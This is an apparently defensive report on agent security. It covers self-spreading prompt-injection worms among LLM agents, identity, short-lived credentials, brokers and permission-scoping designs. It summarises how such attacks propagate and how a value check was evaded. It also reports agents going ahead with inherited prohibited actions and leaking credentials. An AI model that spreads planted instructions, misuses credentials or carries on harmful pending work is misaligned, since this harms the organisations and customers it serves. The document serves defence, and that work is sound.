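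An average over all agents can hide this danger when agents have different roles. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) uses an example with two classes of agent and invented numbers to show that compromises can multiply by passing back and forth between the classes, even when neither class could sustain the spread alone. At the insurer, a worker might compromise its team lead only one time in ten, while a compromised lead compromises 15 of its 32 workers. On average, each compromised worker then leads to 1.5 more through the team lead. The spread within the team will tend to grow until few clean workers remain, although nine out of ten compromised workers never affect another agent.

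An agent can be far more likely to adopt another agent's bad behaviour than to go wrong by itself. Wu and colleagues ran agents through 20 scenarios, each offering a prohibited action. In the four setups they treat as their main evidence, agents took the prohibited action in 0–5% of normal tasks. When an agent inherited another agent's half-finished work, with the harmful step already pending, it went ahead in 40–95% of cases. That was 5 to 45 percentage points more often than when it received the same harmful request directly. The study didn't measure R, because the researchers used a modified model to create the half-finished work and each test covered only one handover. But the results do mean that a low error rate for single agents is weak evidence about how a team will behave.

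### What experiments have measured

Researchers demonstrated the basic mechanism in 2024. Morris II used text that copied itself between email assistants, which automatically stored incoming mail and retrieved it when they wrote new messages. Agent Smith used an image that spread from one simulated agent's memory to others as the agents interacted in pairs. There were one million agents, according to the paper's full title as cited in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026). Prompt Infection spread in a similar way, through text in messages between agents. These were simulations or small, purpose-built systems, but experiments in 2026 have come closer to software that people actually run.

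In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked unmodified copies of OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, on a private network. They ran 2,250 trials across five models. A trial succeeded only if the victim saved the hostile instructions in its own configuration, acted on them after a restart and passed them on. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% to 84% by model. In separate tests of chains up to five agents long, the attack's reach averaged between 3.0 and 4.8 agents. It spread furthest when the instructions travelled in a file or software package that no model had to retype.

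The paper's reproduction numbers, 2.0 to 4.2, call for more caution because Zhang and colleagues obtained them by multiplying the success rates by an assumed five contacts per agent. With one contact per agent, the same rates would give 0.4 to 0.84, and every outbreak would die out.

In a smaller experiment in *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that an idea's spread depended on which agents could message each other. They put six agents on a coding project and gave one of them a belief or goal to spread by message. In the first layout, that agent could write to all the others. In the second, it could write to only one, which could then write to the rest, and far fewer agents adopted the idea. Part of this gap may come from the method, because the researchers had developed their messages in the first layout.

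The same researchers also tested chains of up to ten agents, in which each agent met the next, lost its conversation history and kept only its files. An agent that had copied the hostile text into its main instruction file passed it on in 55% of meetings, so an average of two such meetings per agent would be enough for growth. Results varied greatly by model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 refusing completely and GPT-5.4 about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers could not get purely text-based attacks to spread on a simulated social network, and they found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. Even a brief warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all the spread, and the researchers call the risk real but currently limited.

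Of these studies, *Share-Borne AI Virus* used the setup most like an office. Its assistants had private memories and couldn't message one another. They only read and wrote files that their users exchanged, one of which initially contained a hostile instruction. In 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 assistants each, the instruction's goal reached an average of 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The averages were lower for goals that would breach security, including 27% for Luna and 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

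In the main attack, compromised assistants sent their new files to an outside service run by the attacker, which inserted a fresh copy of the instruction. In a version without the service, tested on a different model, assistants left the instruction out of about a third of the files they wrote at the first step and about two thirds at the second and third. Blocking outside connections would therefore weaken this attack but might not stop it.

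In larger runs with 30 assistants and three hostile files, the attack reached 60% to 100% of assistants. Each assistant compromised early caused an average of 1.3 to 2.1 further compromises, depending on the model. These reproduction numbers are measured, unlike the projection in *AgentWorm*. However, they rest on only 19 to 30 early cases per model, and one assistant that compromised 19 others raised the highest average.

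Exposure limited the spread more than susceptibility did. In the smaller settings, only 18% to 55% of the files that clean assistants read carried the instruction, but when a clean assistant read one that did, it took up the goal 69% to 100% of the time. In results pooled across models, neither the number of assistants nor the density of their connections predicted what share of assistants the attack would reach. Every assistant was reachable in all of these settings, so this result doesn't contradict the case for cutting paths, but it suggests that 44,850 is better understood as an upper limit on how many pairs could affect each other than as an estimate of how many will.

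Which assistants read which files mattered more. In the 30-assistant runs, 53% of compromised assistants compromised no others, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the spread. In one run, a single file written near the start kept compromising new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 compromises. None of these 2026 experiments ran a connected group as large as the insurer's, so an R for 300 agents would be a guess. The insurer can still identify the files and templates that most of its agents read, and a hostile instruction in one of them could do more damage than the average worker's contacts suggest.

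## Giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials

If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of compromise, replacing the one credential they share with 100 narrow ones cuts the expected number of exposed records from about 634 to 10. To make that change, an organisation lists its agents, gives each one an identity, issues credentials to that identity, chooses where to store them and replaces them on a schedule. Identities have to come before credentials because a service can't give a narrow credential to an agent it can't tell apart from the others.

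### Listing the agents

Each agent needs an entry with a named owner, its purpose and the services it uses. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* poses three questions: which non-human identities exist, who owns them and what they can access. Many organisations probably couldn't answer them. *Identity and Authorization* (Kolhe, 2026) cites survey figures showing that 91% of organisations use AI agents but only 10% have a strategy for managing non-human identities. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells identity software, and doesn't explain how the figures were collected.

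At the insurer, the entry for worker 217 might record that it reads repair invoices for household claims and that the head of household claims owns it. This record alone may help someone notice that an invoice reader doesn't need a payments credential.

A spreadsheet that people update by hand will soon be wrong, especially if the system creates agents by itself. The program that starts agents should add the entries and refuse to start an agent that has no owner. Otherwise the insurer will eventually have agents that everyone has forgotten but that still hold working credentials.

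### One identity per type, copy or task

It isn't obvious what should count as one agent. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) leave open whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task.

The simplest choice is to give each type of agent one identity. All the insurer's payment preparers would then authenticate as "payment preparer", and the payments service could apply the right rules to them. But if one of them paid the wrong plumber, the insurer couldn't tell from the log which one it was, and could cut it off only by stopping them all. Giving each running copy its own identity solves both problems.

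Giving each task its own identity narrows access further. A worker would lose access to a claim when it finished the claim, so an attacker who hijacked the worker would have to use that access before then. This requires more record-keeping. If each of the 290 workers takes on 20 tasks a day, the insurer has to issue 5,800 identities daily and be able to trace each one back to a worker.

| One identity for each | What a log entry shows | What revoking the identity stops | Identities the insurer needs |
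|---|---|---|---|
| Type of agent | The role | Every agent in the role | A handful |
| Running copy | The individual worker | That worker | 300 |
| Task | The worker and the claim | One piece of work | About 5,800 a day |

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design that nobody has fully built, combines the last two. An agent in the cloud gets a new key for each task, while an agent on a developer's laptop keeps its key until its permission expires. For the insurer, a reasonable compromise would be to give each running copy its own identity and write the claim number into every short-lived token. The services could then limit a worker to its current claim, and the insurer would have only 300 identities to manage.

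### Acting as a user, and acting for one

Many agents have no identity of their own and log in with a person's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, by Fisher and Galluzzo, describes this as a common way to get an agent working quickly. Because the agent acts as the user, the service can't distinguish the agent's actions from the user's.

Suppose the claims manager lets worker 217 use the manager's own login. The worker can now open everything the manager can, including systems unrelated to claims. If the worker approves a fraudulent payment, the manager's name appears in the log, even if the manager was asleep at the time. If the insurer cancels the login, it locks the manager out too.

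An agent acts on a user's behalf when it has its own identity and its credential names both the agent and the user. OAuth, the most widely used standard for giving a program limited access to an account without sharing the password, has a type of token that names a subject, the person whose authority is being used, and an actor, the program using it. The same type of token can carry authority from one agent to another. The log then records that worker 217 approved the payment under the manager's authority, and the insurer can revoke only that worker's access.

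### How a workload identity is issued

The first credential is the hardest to handle. If a worker needs a password to collect its credentials, someone must store that password where the worker can read it, and an intruder may be able to read it too. A workload identity avoids this problem because the system inspects the running program instead of requiring a secret.

The main standard for this is SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone. SPIRE is software that implements it. It has a central server that signs identities and a helper program on each machine, as SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains. SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", but it is not an AI agent.

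An administrator first registers worker 217 with the server. According to SecureW2's vendor guide *Workload Identity*, the entry contains the name the worker will receive, the properties a process must have to receive it, and the machine whose helper may obtain it.

The helper then has to prove that its machine is genuine. Depending on the setup, the server checks this using the cloud provider's records, a security chip in the machine or a token from the system that manages the containers. If the machine passes, the server gives the helper an identity of its own.

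When worker 217 starts, it requests an identity from the helper over a connection that stays within the machine, without presenting a password. The helper compares properties of the requesting process, such as its container and user account, with the registered ones. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* describes these as checks at two levels, the machine and the process. If both match, the worker receives a short-lived signed certificate or token, which the helper replaces before it expires.

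The worker can now present its certificate to the records service, which checks the signature and expiry date before accepting the connection, as JumpCloud's *What is SPIFFE/SPIRE SVIDs for Agents?* explains. If a service accepts only a conventional password or key, the worker can use its identity to log in to a secret store instead. *AI Identity* (2026) gives the example of HashiCorp's Vault, which has accepted SPIFFE identities directly since version 1.21.

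None of these checks covers the model's behaviour. A worker that has just read a hostile invoice keeps its identity because it is still in the right container on the right machine. The checks also can't distinguish between agents that share a process. Some agent software runs an orchestrator and its sub-agents inside one program, in which case SPIRE couldn't tell which of them made a request. To give each worker its own identity, the insurer has to run the workers as separate processes and register properties that differ between them. Thirty workers started from the same template under the same account could easily all match one registration entry.

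### A 15-minute token and a 90-day key

Suppose the insurer's 1,200 credentials, four for each agent, are all keys that last 90 days. If a worker leaks one into a log file, anyone who reads the log in the next few weeks can probably use it. A 15-minute token lasts 1/8,640 as long, so it will have expired before almost anyone reads the log.

The risk doesn't fall by a factor of 8,640, though, because many attackers act quickly. In the attack on Hugging Face, stolen credentials appeared on the agents' message board 26 minutes after a server disclosed them. A 15-minute token would have expired by then, so the agents reading the board couldn't have used it. The agent that stole it could still have used it by acting immediately.

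Short lifetimes also require automation. If the insurer keeps all 1,200 tokens current around the clock, it needs 115,200 renewals a day, or a little more than one a second. With 90-day keys, it would need only about 13 a day, which a person could do by hand. A computer can easily handle the higher load, which is small compared with the agents' 600,000 daily tool calls. The bigger drawback is that the agents now depend on the token issuer, and all 300 lose access if it fails for 15 minutes.

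Many OAuth systems avoid frequent logins by also giving the program a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that it exchanges for new access tokens. A thief who takes the refresh token can do the same, so an organisation that uses 15-minute access tokens should check what its agents use to renew them. Workload identity helps because a worker can pass a new inspection instead of storing a refresh token.

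### Making a stolen token useless elsewhere

A short-lived token is still a bearer token, usable by anyone who holds it, unless it is tied to a particular place or program. The simplest tie is an audience restriction, which names the one service that may accept the token. A worker can specify an audience when it requests a token from SPIRE, according to Evertrust, another vendor. If an intruder in the insurer's document store collects the tokens that workers send there, the payments service will refuse them as long as it checks the audience, because they name the document store.

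An audience restriction doesn't stop the thief from using the token at the document store itself. To prevent that, the insurer needs sender-constrained tokens, which work only with the private key of the program they were issued to. There are two common ways to bind a token to a key.

In mutual TLS, the worker and the service each present a certificate and prove that they hold the matching private key when they open an encrypted connection. The token contains a fingerprint of the worker's certificate, and the service refuses the token if it arrives over a connection opened with a different certificate. This can be awkward when a proxy between them ends the encrypted connection, because the service then has no direct proof of who opened it.

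The other method, Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), puts the proof in the request. The token contains a fingerprint of the worker's public key. For every request, the worker signs a small statement with its private key. The statement contains the request's address and type, the time and a number the worker never reuses. The service checks that the signature matches the fingerprint and that the statement belongs to this request. A thief who copies the token can't sign a new statement, and a copied statement won't work for a different request.

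A thief can still use a stolen token if they can also present the victim's identity. If the private key is a file beside the token, an intruder can copy both. Storing the key in a security chip prevents copying, but malicious software on the same machine may be able to use the chip to sign. In Ganesan's design, a separate program holds the keys and signs only for processes it started, and high-risk actions also need a person's approval. Ganesan acknowledges that the check on processes is weaker on systems that can't reliably establish which process started another. The design also doesn't cover an attacker with administrator rights on a developer's machine.

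An attacker who hijacks an agent doesn't need to steal its credentials. When malicious instructions in an invoice lead worker 217 to prepare a bad payment, the worker signs the request with its own key, and every check passes. Sender constraint confines the attacker to the worker's own machine, which makes an attack slower and easier to trace, but separate controls have to limit what the worker may do.

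### The Salesloft Drift thefts

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens against customers of Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Customers had connected Drift to other services, chiefly Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records, and Drift held the tokens for those connections. Drift's owner, Salesloft, said the intruders were in its GitHub account between March and June, later reached Drift's cloud environment, and took the tokens from there, according to SecurityWeek.

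The attackers used the tokens to export data in bulk from about 8 to 18 August, according to *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They then searched the data for further credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched its stolen support records and found 104 of its API tokens, which it replaced. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, after the main thefts had ended.

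CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* compares two of the more than 700 customers that the thieves targeted. Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the Drift token only from a list of network addresses, so the stolen token failed. Zscaler, another security company, had no such list and lost customer data. It had stopped using Drift in July but left the token active to make sure that nothing still depended on it, and planned to retire it by the end of August.

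An address list is a crude form of sender constraint, but it worked. Finding out which addresses each supplier uses and keeping the list up to date takes a lot of effort, and many services don't offer the feature. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) recommends DPoP as a further protection, and Okta's chief security officer told CyberScoop that DPoP could have avoided the central problem. Okta sells products that support DPoP. The claim is plausible but depends on where Drift would have kept the private keys. If Drift had stored them with the tokens, the thieves could have taken both.

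Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes how, from late October 2025, attackers also stole and reused Salesforce tokens through another connected application, Gainsight.

### Keeping secrets out of the agent

Developers often give an agent its secrets through environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) or a configuration file. This is convenient, but any code running inside the agent can usually read the secrets, and so can the model if it has a tool for reading files or running commands. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) point out in *CapSeal* that such an agent can both use and reveal the same credential.

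An agent may reveal a credential without any attacker. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file, read all the variables on the computer instead, and leaked live passwords. Badly written tools also cause many leaks. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent), a 10% random sample from one public marketplace. They searched the sample for suspicious code and text, ran the candidates in isolation with fake credentials, and found that 520 skills, or 3.1%, leaked credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious. Among the accidental flaws, about 73% came from messages that programmers print while looking for bugs. Ordinary software sends these messages to a screen or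 a log, but agent software commonly feeds them to the model, which can repeat them to anyone who asks.

A credential broker keeps credentials away from the agent. When worker 217 needs a customer record, it sends the broker a request with either no credential or a placeholder for one. The broker checks the worker's identity and whether it is allowed to make this call. It then adds the real credential, sends the request to the records service and passes the answer back.

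*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such an arrangement in healthcare, where a small broker runs in its own container beside each agent. An audit of the organisation's agents had found credentials in start-up scripts and in files that any user on the machine could read. With the broker in place, the agents' containers held no credentials. *aiAuthZ* (2026) adds that with a broker, an agent gains much less by going around the approved route, because a tool that bypasses the broker has no access to secrets.

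An attacker who hijacks the worker can still send requests through the broker while the hijack lasts, but can't take the credential and use it later from somewhere else. The broker can also limit how many requests the worker makes and how much data each one contains. Most importantly, it has to control where requests go. If the worker could name any address, an attacker could have the broker send the credential to the attacker's own server. Ganesan's design addresses the same danger by having the software around the model, never the model itself, determine which service is at the other end of the connection.

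Most of the evidence for brokers is reasoning of this sort. Jin and colleagues, for example, have built a prototype and published a plan for testing it.

### The broker as a target

A single broker for the whole insurer would hold all 1,200 secrets. If an attacker has a 0.1% chance a month of compromising any given agent, and the same chance of compromising the broker, the average number of secrets stolen is the same either way. With four secrets in each agent's environment, it is 300 × 0.1% × 4 = 1.2 a month. With one broker, it is 0.1% × 1,200 = 1.2 a month. But compromising the broker would expose all 1,200 secrets at once, while compromising an agent would expose only four.

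So a broker is worthwhile only if it is much harder to compromise than an agent. It should be, because it needs no language model, doesn't have to interpret invoices and does one small job. If the broker's risk of compromise is a tenth of an agent's, the average falls to 0.12 secrets a month. Even then, the insurer might not want all its secrets in one place. A broker for each team would hold about 130 secrets. A broker beside each agent would hold only four, though a hijacked agent could reach it more easily. In each case, the broker should use short-lived tokens wherever a service accepts them. Ganesan notes that secrets in a vault or proxy are generally still bearer tokens, so whoever breaks in can use them anywhere.

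Drift was in effect a broker for hundreds of companies, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the secrets service in July 2026 exposed 956 secrets. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had a similar but simpler weakness. In January 2026 researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that anyone on the internet could read and change its database, because the site's developer had left out the rules restricting who could see which rows. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained authentication tokens for 1.5 million agents, and a visitor could have used any agent's token to post as that agent. Private messages were also exposed, including some in which agents had exchanged working keys for other services. The site closed the last gap about three hours after Wiz first made contact.

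Every Moltbook agent had its own credential, but this didn't help once all the credentials were readable in one table. The site could have avoided storing them by having each agent authenticate with a private key. Moltbook would then have needed only the public keys, and a list of 1.5 million public keys is of little use to a thief. The agents' owners would still have had to protect the private keys, but nobody could have stolen them all from one database.

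The tokens also gave little evidence of who was using them. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, and Fortune (2026) quotes Wiz's Gal Nagli saying that the platform couldn't verify whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. A workload identity at least shows which program is running and where, but only on machines the organisation can inspect.

### Replacing credentials

Rotation means replacing a credential regularly, whether or not anyone suspects a theft. Short-lived tokens are replaced automatically, but most organisations will have some services that accept only a long-lived key. To replace one of these safely, the insurer issues a new key, moves the agents to it, confirms that nothing still uses the old key, and then revokes it. Zscaler was still checking whether anything used its old token when the thieves used it. This check is necessary, but spending a few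 days on it would have carried less risk than spending several weeks. A broker can shorten the check considerably, because the insurer changes the key in one place and the broker's log shows whether anything still uses the old one.

Organisations are slow to revoke credentials even after a leak. In January 2026, GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, retested credentials that had leaked publicly and worked in 2022. More than 64% still worked. It also found 24,008 secrets in public GitHub configuration files that connect agents to tools, and confirmed that 2,117 were valid. GitGuardian benefits from reporting large numbers, but it is easy to confirm that a key is valid. It partly blames setup guides, since several popular ones tell developers to put keys directly in the configuration file.

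A leaked secret still needs to be replaced after it is deleted from a file. Chen and colleagues found that secrets developers had removed from 107 original projects were still in more than 50 independent copies.

The insurer should also rotate the keys that sign its tokens, including the SPIRE server's. Short token lifetimes don't help if an intruder takes the signing key, as OpenAI's agents did with the package store's key.

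### What tool servers accept

An agent can use short-lived, sender-constrained tokens only if the service it calls supports them. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its first version didn't require authentication. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how remote MCP servers authenticate callers.

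The researchers used two search engines that index internet-connected machines to find 28,715 candidates, then sent each one the protocol's opening message. This identified 7,973 live servers, and a manual check of 100 found one mistake. About 41% of the servers offered their tools with no authentication, 29% relied on a fixed token or key, and 30% used OAuth.

Most of the open servers in a random sample were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive on them, so the 41% is less alarming than it first appears. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had exposed by mistake, with more than 5,000 records that included names, phone numbers and physical addresses. The survey also couldn't find servers inside private networks, where an insurer would probably keep its own.

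Operators of the 29% of servers with fixed keys haven't given agents a short-lived alternative, so a broker is the best available protection. OAuth is safer in principle, but many operators have implemented it badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of the OAuth servers in detail and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. On 114 of them, an anonymous program could register any return address, so an attacker could receive a login code meant for the user's program. On 81, a program could skip or weaken the check that the program completing a login is the one that started it.

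These 119 servers are not typical of all 2,428 that use OAuth. The researchers could test only servers that let new programs register themselves, and they had to exclude 316 with strict access controls, which were probably among the better protected. A separate audit, *Exposed by Design* (2026), found authentication weaknesses on 380 of the 414 servers it tested. It reports that about 92% of the servers it discovered lacked OAuth, compared with about 70% in the larger survey, perhaps because the two studies searched for servers differently. Both found that many operators have left authentication unfinished, so the insurer should test any outside tool server before trusting it with a customer's data.

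### Existing standards or a new scheme

Fisher and Galluzzo argue in *Back to the Future* that most of this problem is old. Shared passwords, keys that never expire and overly broad permissions have troubled identity systems for decades, and OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP already address them. Fisher and Galluzzo expect these standards to need changes for agents but recommend building on them. Companies and industry groups that wrote to NIST earlier in the year mostly took a similar position. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises a consensus that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

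Others want new approaches to identity and authorization. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that systems designed for people and ordinary services don't extend cleanly to agents, and that agents need their own category and authorization model. astral100 (2026), in *Re*, asked NIST to include decentralised identifiers, which are names that the holder controls through a cryptographic key, without an account at a central provider. A reader from the company Hushmesh, commenting under the NIST article, argued that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that issued it and that organisation's staff, servers and keys. When agents from many organisations work together, each organisation has to rely on all the others' arrangements, so the commenter called for a new architecture.

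Most participants on both sides sell or promote what they recommend, and they have somewhat different systems in mind. The insurer runs its own 300 agents on machines it controls, so it can inspect them and issue their identities itself, and a decentralised scheme would add little. The case for a decentralised scheme is stronger when one of the insurer's agents has to deal with a repair company's booking agent, because neither company controls the other's identity system. But a decentralised identifier would show only that the booking agent holds a certain key. Someone would still have to vouch that the key belongs to the repair company, and the agent could still have been hijacked.

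NIST has put this harder case aside for now. The concept paper by Booth and colleagues limits the first project to agents within an enterprise and excludes outside agents from untrusted sources. The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that runs the project, took comments on the paper from February to April 2026 and has since published a summary of them. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still gives its status as soliciting comments, now on a rolling basis with no closing date. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the page now uses for AI.)

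The project is supposed to produce a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. The insurer doesn't have to wait for the guide. Fisher and Galluzzo write that organisations can already issue narrowly scoped tokens restricted to one audience.

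## Deciding what each agent may do

A narrowly scoped token protects the insurer only if somebody has worked out the right scope, and with agents this has to happen before the agent has chosen its plan. A worker agent that starts with one plumber's invoice may turn out to need the policy record, a second quote and a letter from the customer's landlord, which nobody could have listed in advance. A narrow grant would stop the agent when it needs the landlord's letter, but a grant broad enough for any claim would also allow much of what an attacker might want to do.

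A tool can be necessary for one task and dangerous in another. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that can send email. The agent needs that permission if the user asks it to email Alice an update. It doesn't need it to summarize unread messages, and one of those messages may contain an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger.

Even a clearly stated task doesn't determine which permissions an agent needs. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that must write a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or fetch a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. If either report would be good enough, the outside service is unnecessary. But a reviewer who saw only the plan to use that service would find that the plan required every permission requested.

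### Four ways to set permissions

A fixed role lists what one kind of agent may use. Microsoft's *least privilege for ai agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends this method and warns that an agent without a managed identity and role-based permissions may read or change more than its owner intended. The insurer could define an "invoice reader" and a "payment preparer", and an auditor could check both lists in an afternoon. But a role has to cover the widest task its holder will ever do. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent that installs security patches and can therefore write anywhere in a computer's files. When an insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, the agent deletes the logs because its role permits this.

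Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, calls the problem "persistent over-privilege". Noyan would still use the role to set the maximum permissions, but would have a classifier choose a smaller set for each task and would forbid certain combinations outright.

Rules can also refer to attributes (properties of agents, tools and data) instead of naming each agent. The rule "No agent from an unverified source may use a sensitive tool" covers all 300 of the insurer's agents and any it adds later. SEAgent, a defence built by Ji and colleagues, works this way. Its protection depends on every agent and tool being labelled correctly.

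Roles and attributes both need some way to describe the data that a permission covers. In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each application arranges its data as a tree. A calendar divides into years, months and days, and the insurer's tree might run from household claims to a single claim to its invoices. A permission pairs part of the tree with an action, such as reading October 2026. When an agent makes a call, the application works out which permissions the call requires. AC4A subtracts the ones the agent has and allows the call only if none are left. AC4A relies on the application to describe its calls correctly, so if the calendar described a deletion as a read, it would let a read-only agent delete things. Sharma and Grossman also acknowledge that AC4A can't make an agent do the right thing with its permissions.

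Other systems derive permissions from the task. In Progent, a language model reads the user's request before any outside content has arrived and writes rules about which tools the agent may call and with which values. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. As the agent learns more, the model proposes new rules, and a solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether they would permit anything the old ones did not. If they only narrow the agent's options, Progent adopts them automatically. For example, once the agent has learned that the user's Slack name is alice, a new rule can limit its Slack messages to alice. Rules that would permit more need approval. Progent's security therefore depends on the user's request and the approver being trustworthy.

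*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PAuth, a design in which the service being called works out what the task implies. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. A model at Chase translates this request into a short program, and ordinary code extracts from it the one payment that Chase should expect. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, a $100 payment to Citi goes through, but Chase asks the user about a $101 payment. PAuth relies on each service's model to translate the task correctly, each service to report its own data truthfully, and the user to review the task before submitting it.

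The fourth approach fits permissions to a plan that the agent has already proposed. In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), a program outside the model finds the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the plan and asks the user for any that are missing. MiniScope trusts the user's decisions and assumes that each service behaves as documented. It can't detect a needlessly intrusive plan, which was Zhou and Zhang's concern. There may also be several smallest sets. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that *MiniScope* uses a cost model to pick one but doesn't discuss whether that choice is unique.

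| System | What it controls | What it must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | The tools and services each kind of agent may use | The person who defined the role |
| SEAgent | The routes information may take to a tool | The labels and the written rules |
| AC4A | The parts of an application's data an agent may touch | The application's description of its calls |
| Progent | The tools and values allowed during a task | The user's request and the approver |
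| PAuth | The exact call, including its values | Each service's model and the user's wording |
| MiniScope | The OAuth scopes a plan may use | The user's choices and the services |

The claims manager's goal, to clear the weekend's burst-pipe claims, includes no payee or amount, so a system that derives permissions from the task has little information to use. "Draft the payment for claim 4471" is much more specific, but an agent acting as team lead wrote that instruction, not the manager. The insurer will therefore need fixed rules that apply regardless of the permissions its agents derive.

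### Checking the values in each call

An agent may have permission to issue refunds without being authorized to send a particular refund to a particular account. Many tools for building agents don't distinguish between the two. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent can call, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. They may check that an account number has the right format, but an attacker's account number would also pass that check.

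Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a simulated shop in which a hijacked agent tried to change the account that receives the shop's income. LangChain's normal process made the change. Mellafe Zuvic's guard, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the new account wasn't on a list from the shop's operator.

ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared evasion attempts and all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that was shown the guard's reasons for refusing. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate calls. These tests were small and run by the guard's own developer, but they exposed a mistake in an early version, which refused any amount greater than the ceiling. An attacker could evade that check by submitting the special value "not a number", which isn't greater than anything. The current version requires the amount to be an ordinary number within the permitted range.

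Narrower OAuth scopes don't solve this. A scope might permit transfers of up to $500, but Sharma and colleagues point out that an agent whose user asked it to pay $100 shouldn't be able to pay $499. And if the user asks the agent to transfer a quarter of a balance, nobody can write a scope for that amount in advance, because it isn't known until the bank reports the balance.

Besides values, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists other levels at which an agent can have too much access: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, how much of the result goes back to the model, and what a sub-agent receives. The insurer could check every payment carefully and still return a customer's entire medical file to a worker that needed one date.

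### Permissions that are dangerous together

Suppose one of the insurer's workers can read medical reports but can't contact anyone, and another can write to customers but can't open medical reports. Each worker's permissions would pass a review on their own. But the first worker's summary reaches the second through the team lead, and the second could put it in a letter to the wrong person. A guard that checks the second worker's call would allow it, because the customer is known and the tool is permitted. Ji and colleagues describe the same problem on Android phones, where an app that could read a user's Gmail credentials but had no internet access passed them to an app that had it. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) suggests looking for such combinations across all of an organisation's agents at the design stage.

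Forbidding the combination everywhere would be too strict, because the insurer sometimes has to write to customers about their injuries. Information-flow control instead attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. A confidentiality label records who may receive the data, and an integrity label records whether it came from a trustworthy source. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result inherits the restrictions of both. If a worker summarises Ms Ortiz's medical report together with an emailed invoice, the summary may go only to people allowed to see her report, and it counts as untrusted because of the invoice. The guard on the messaging service checks the letter's recipient against the label, which works even if nobody has detected an attack.

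CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, divides the work between two models. One writes a small program from the user's request and never reads outside content. The other reads documents and extracts values but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks every tool call against the policy before making it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that because the plan is code, ordinary security analysis can examine it before it runs. FIDES, also from 2025 and designed by Costa and colleagues, keeps the usual loop in which an agent acts, reads the result and decides what to do next. Trusted code around each tool labels the result, and the labels stay attached to the data throughout the loop.

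Fixing the plan in advance doesn't protect the values it uses. Ji and colleagues tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to let in their daughter, whose ID was in a recent message, but an attacker had added a different ID to that message. CaMeL followed its plan exactly and gave the attacker access to the front door. A rule requiring a trusted ID for door access would have prevented this, but it would also have shut out the daughter, because her real ID arrived in the same untrusted message.

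Information-flow systems therefore need authorised exceptions. Endorsement lets untrusted data influence a protected decision, for instance after the owner has confirmed the ID. Declassification lets restricted data go to someone new. The insurer couldn't operate without endorsement, because nearly every payment amount comes from an outsider's invoice. It has to decide what makes such an amount acceptable, since the labels don't determine that. These systems also have engineering drawbacks. Shi and colleagues note that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's architecture and reduces how much useful work the agent gets done, and that someone has to label FIDES's data sources beforehand.

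### Attacks stopped and work lost

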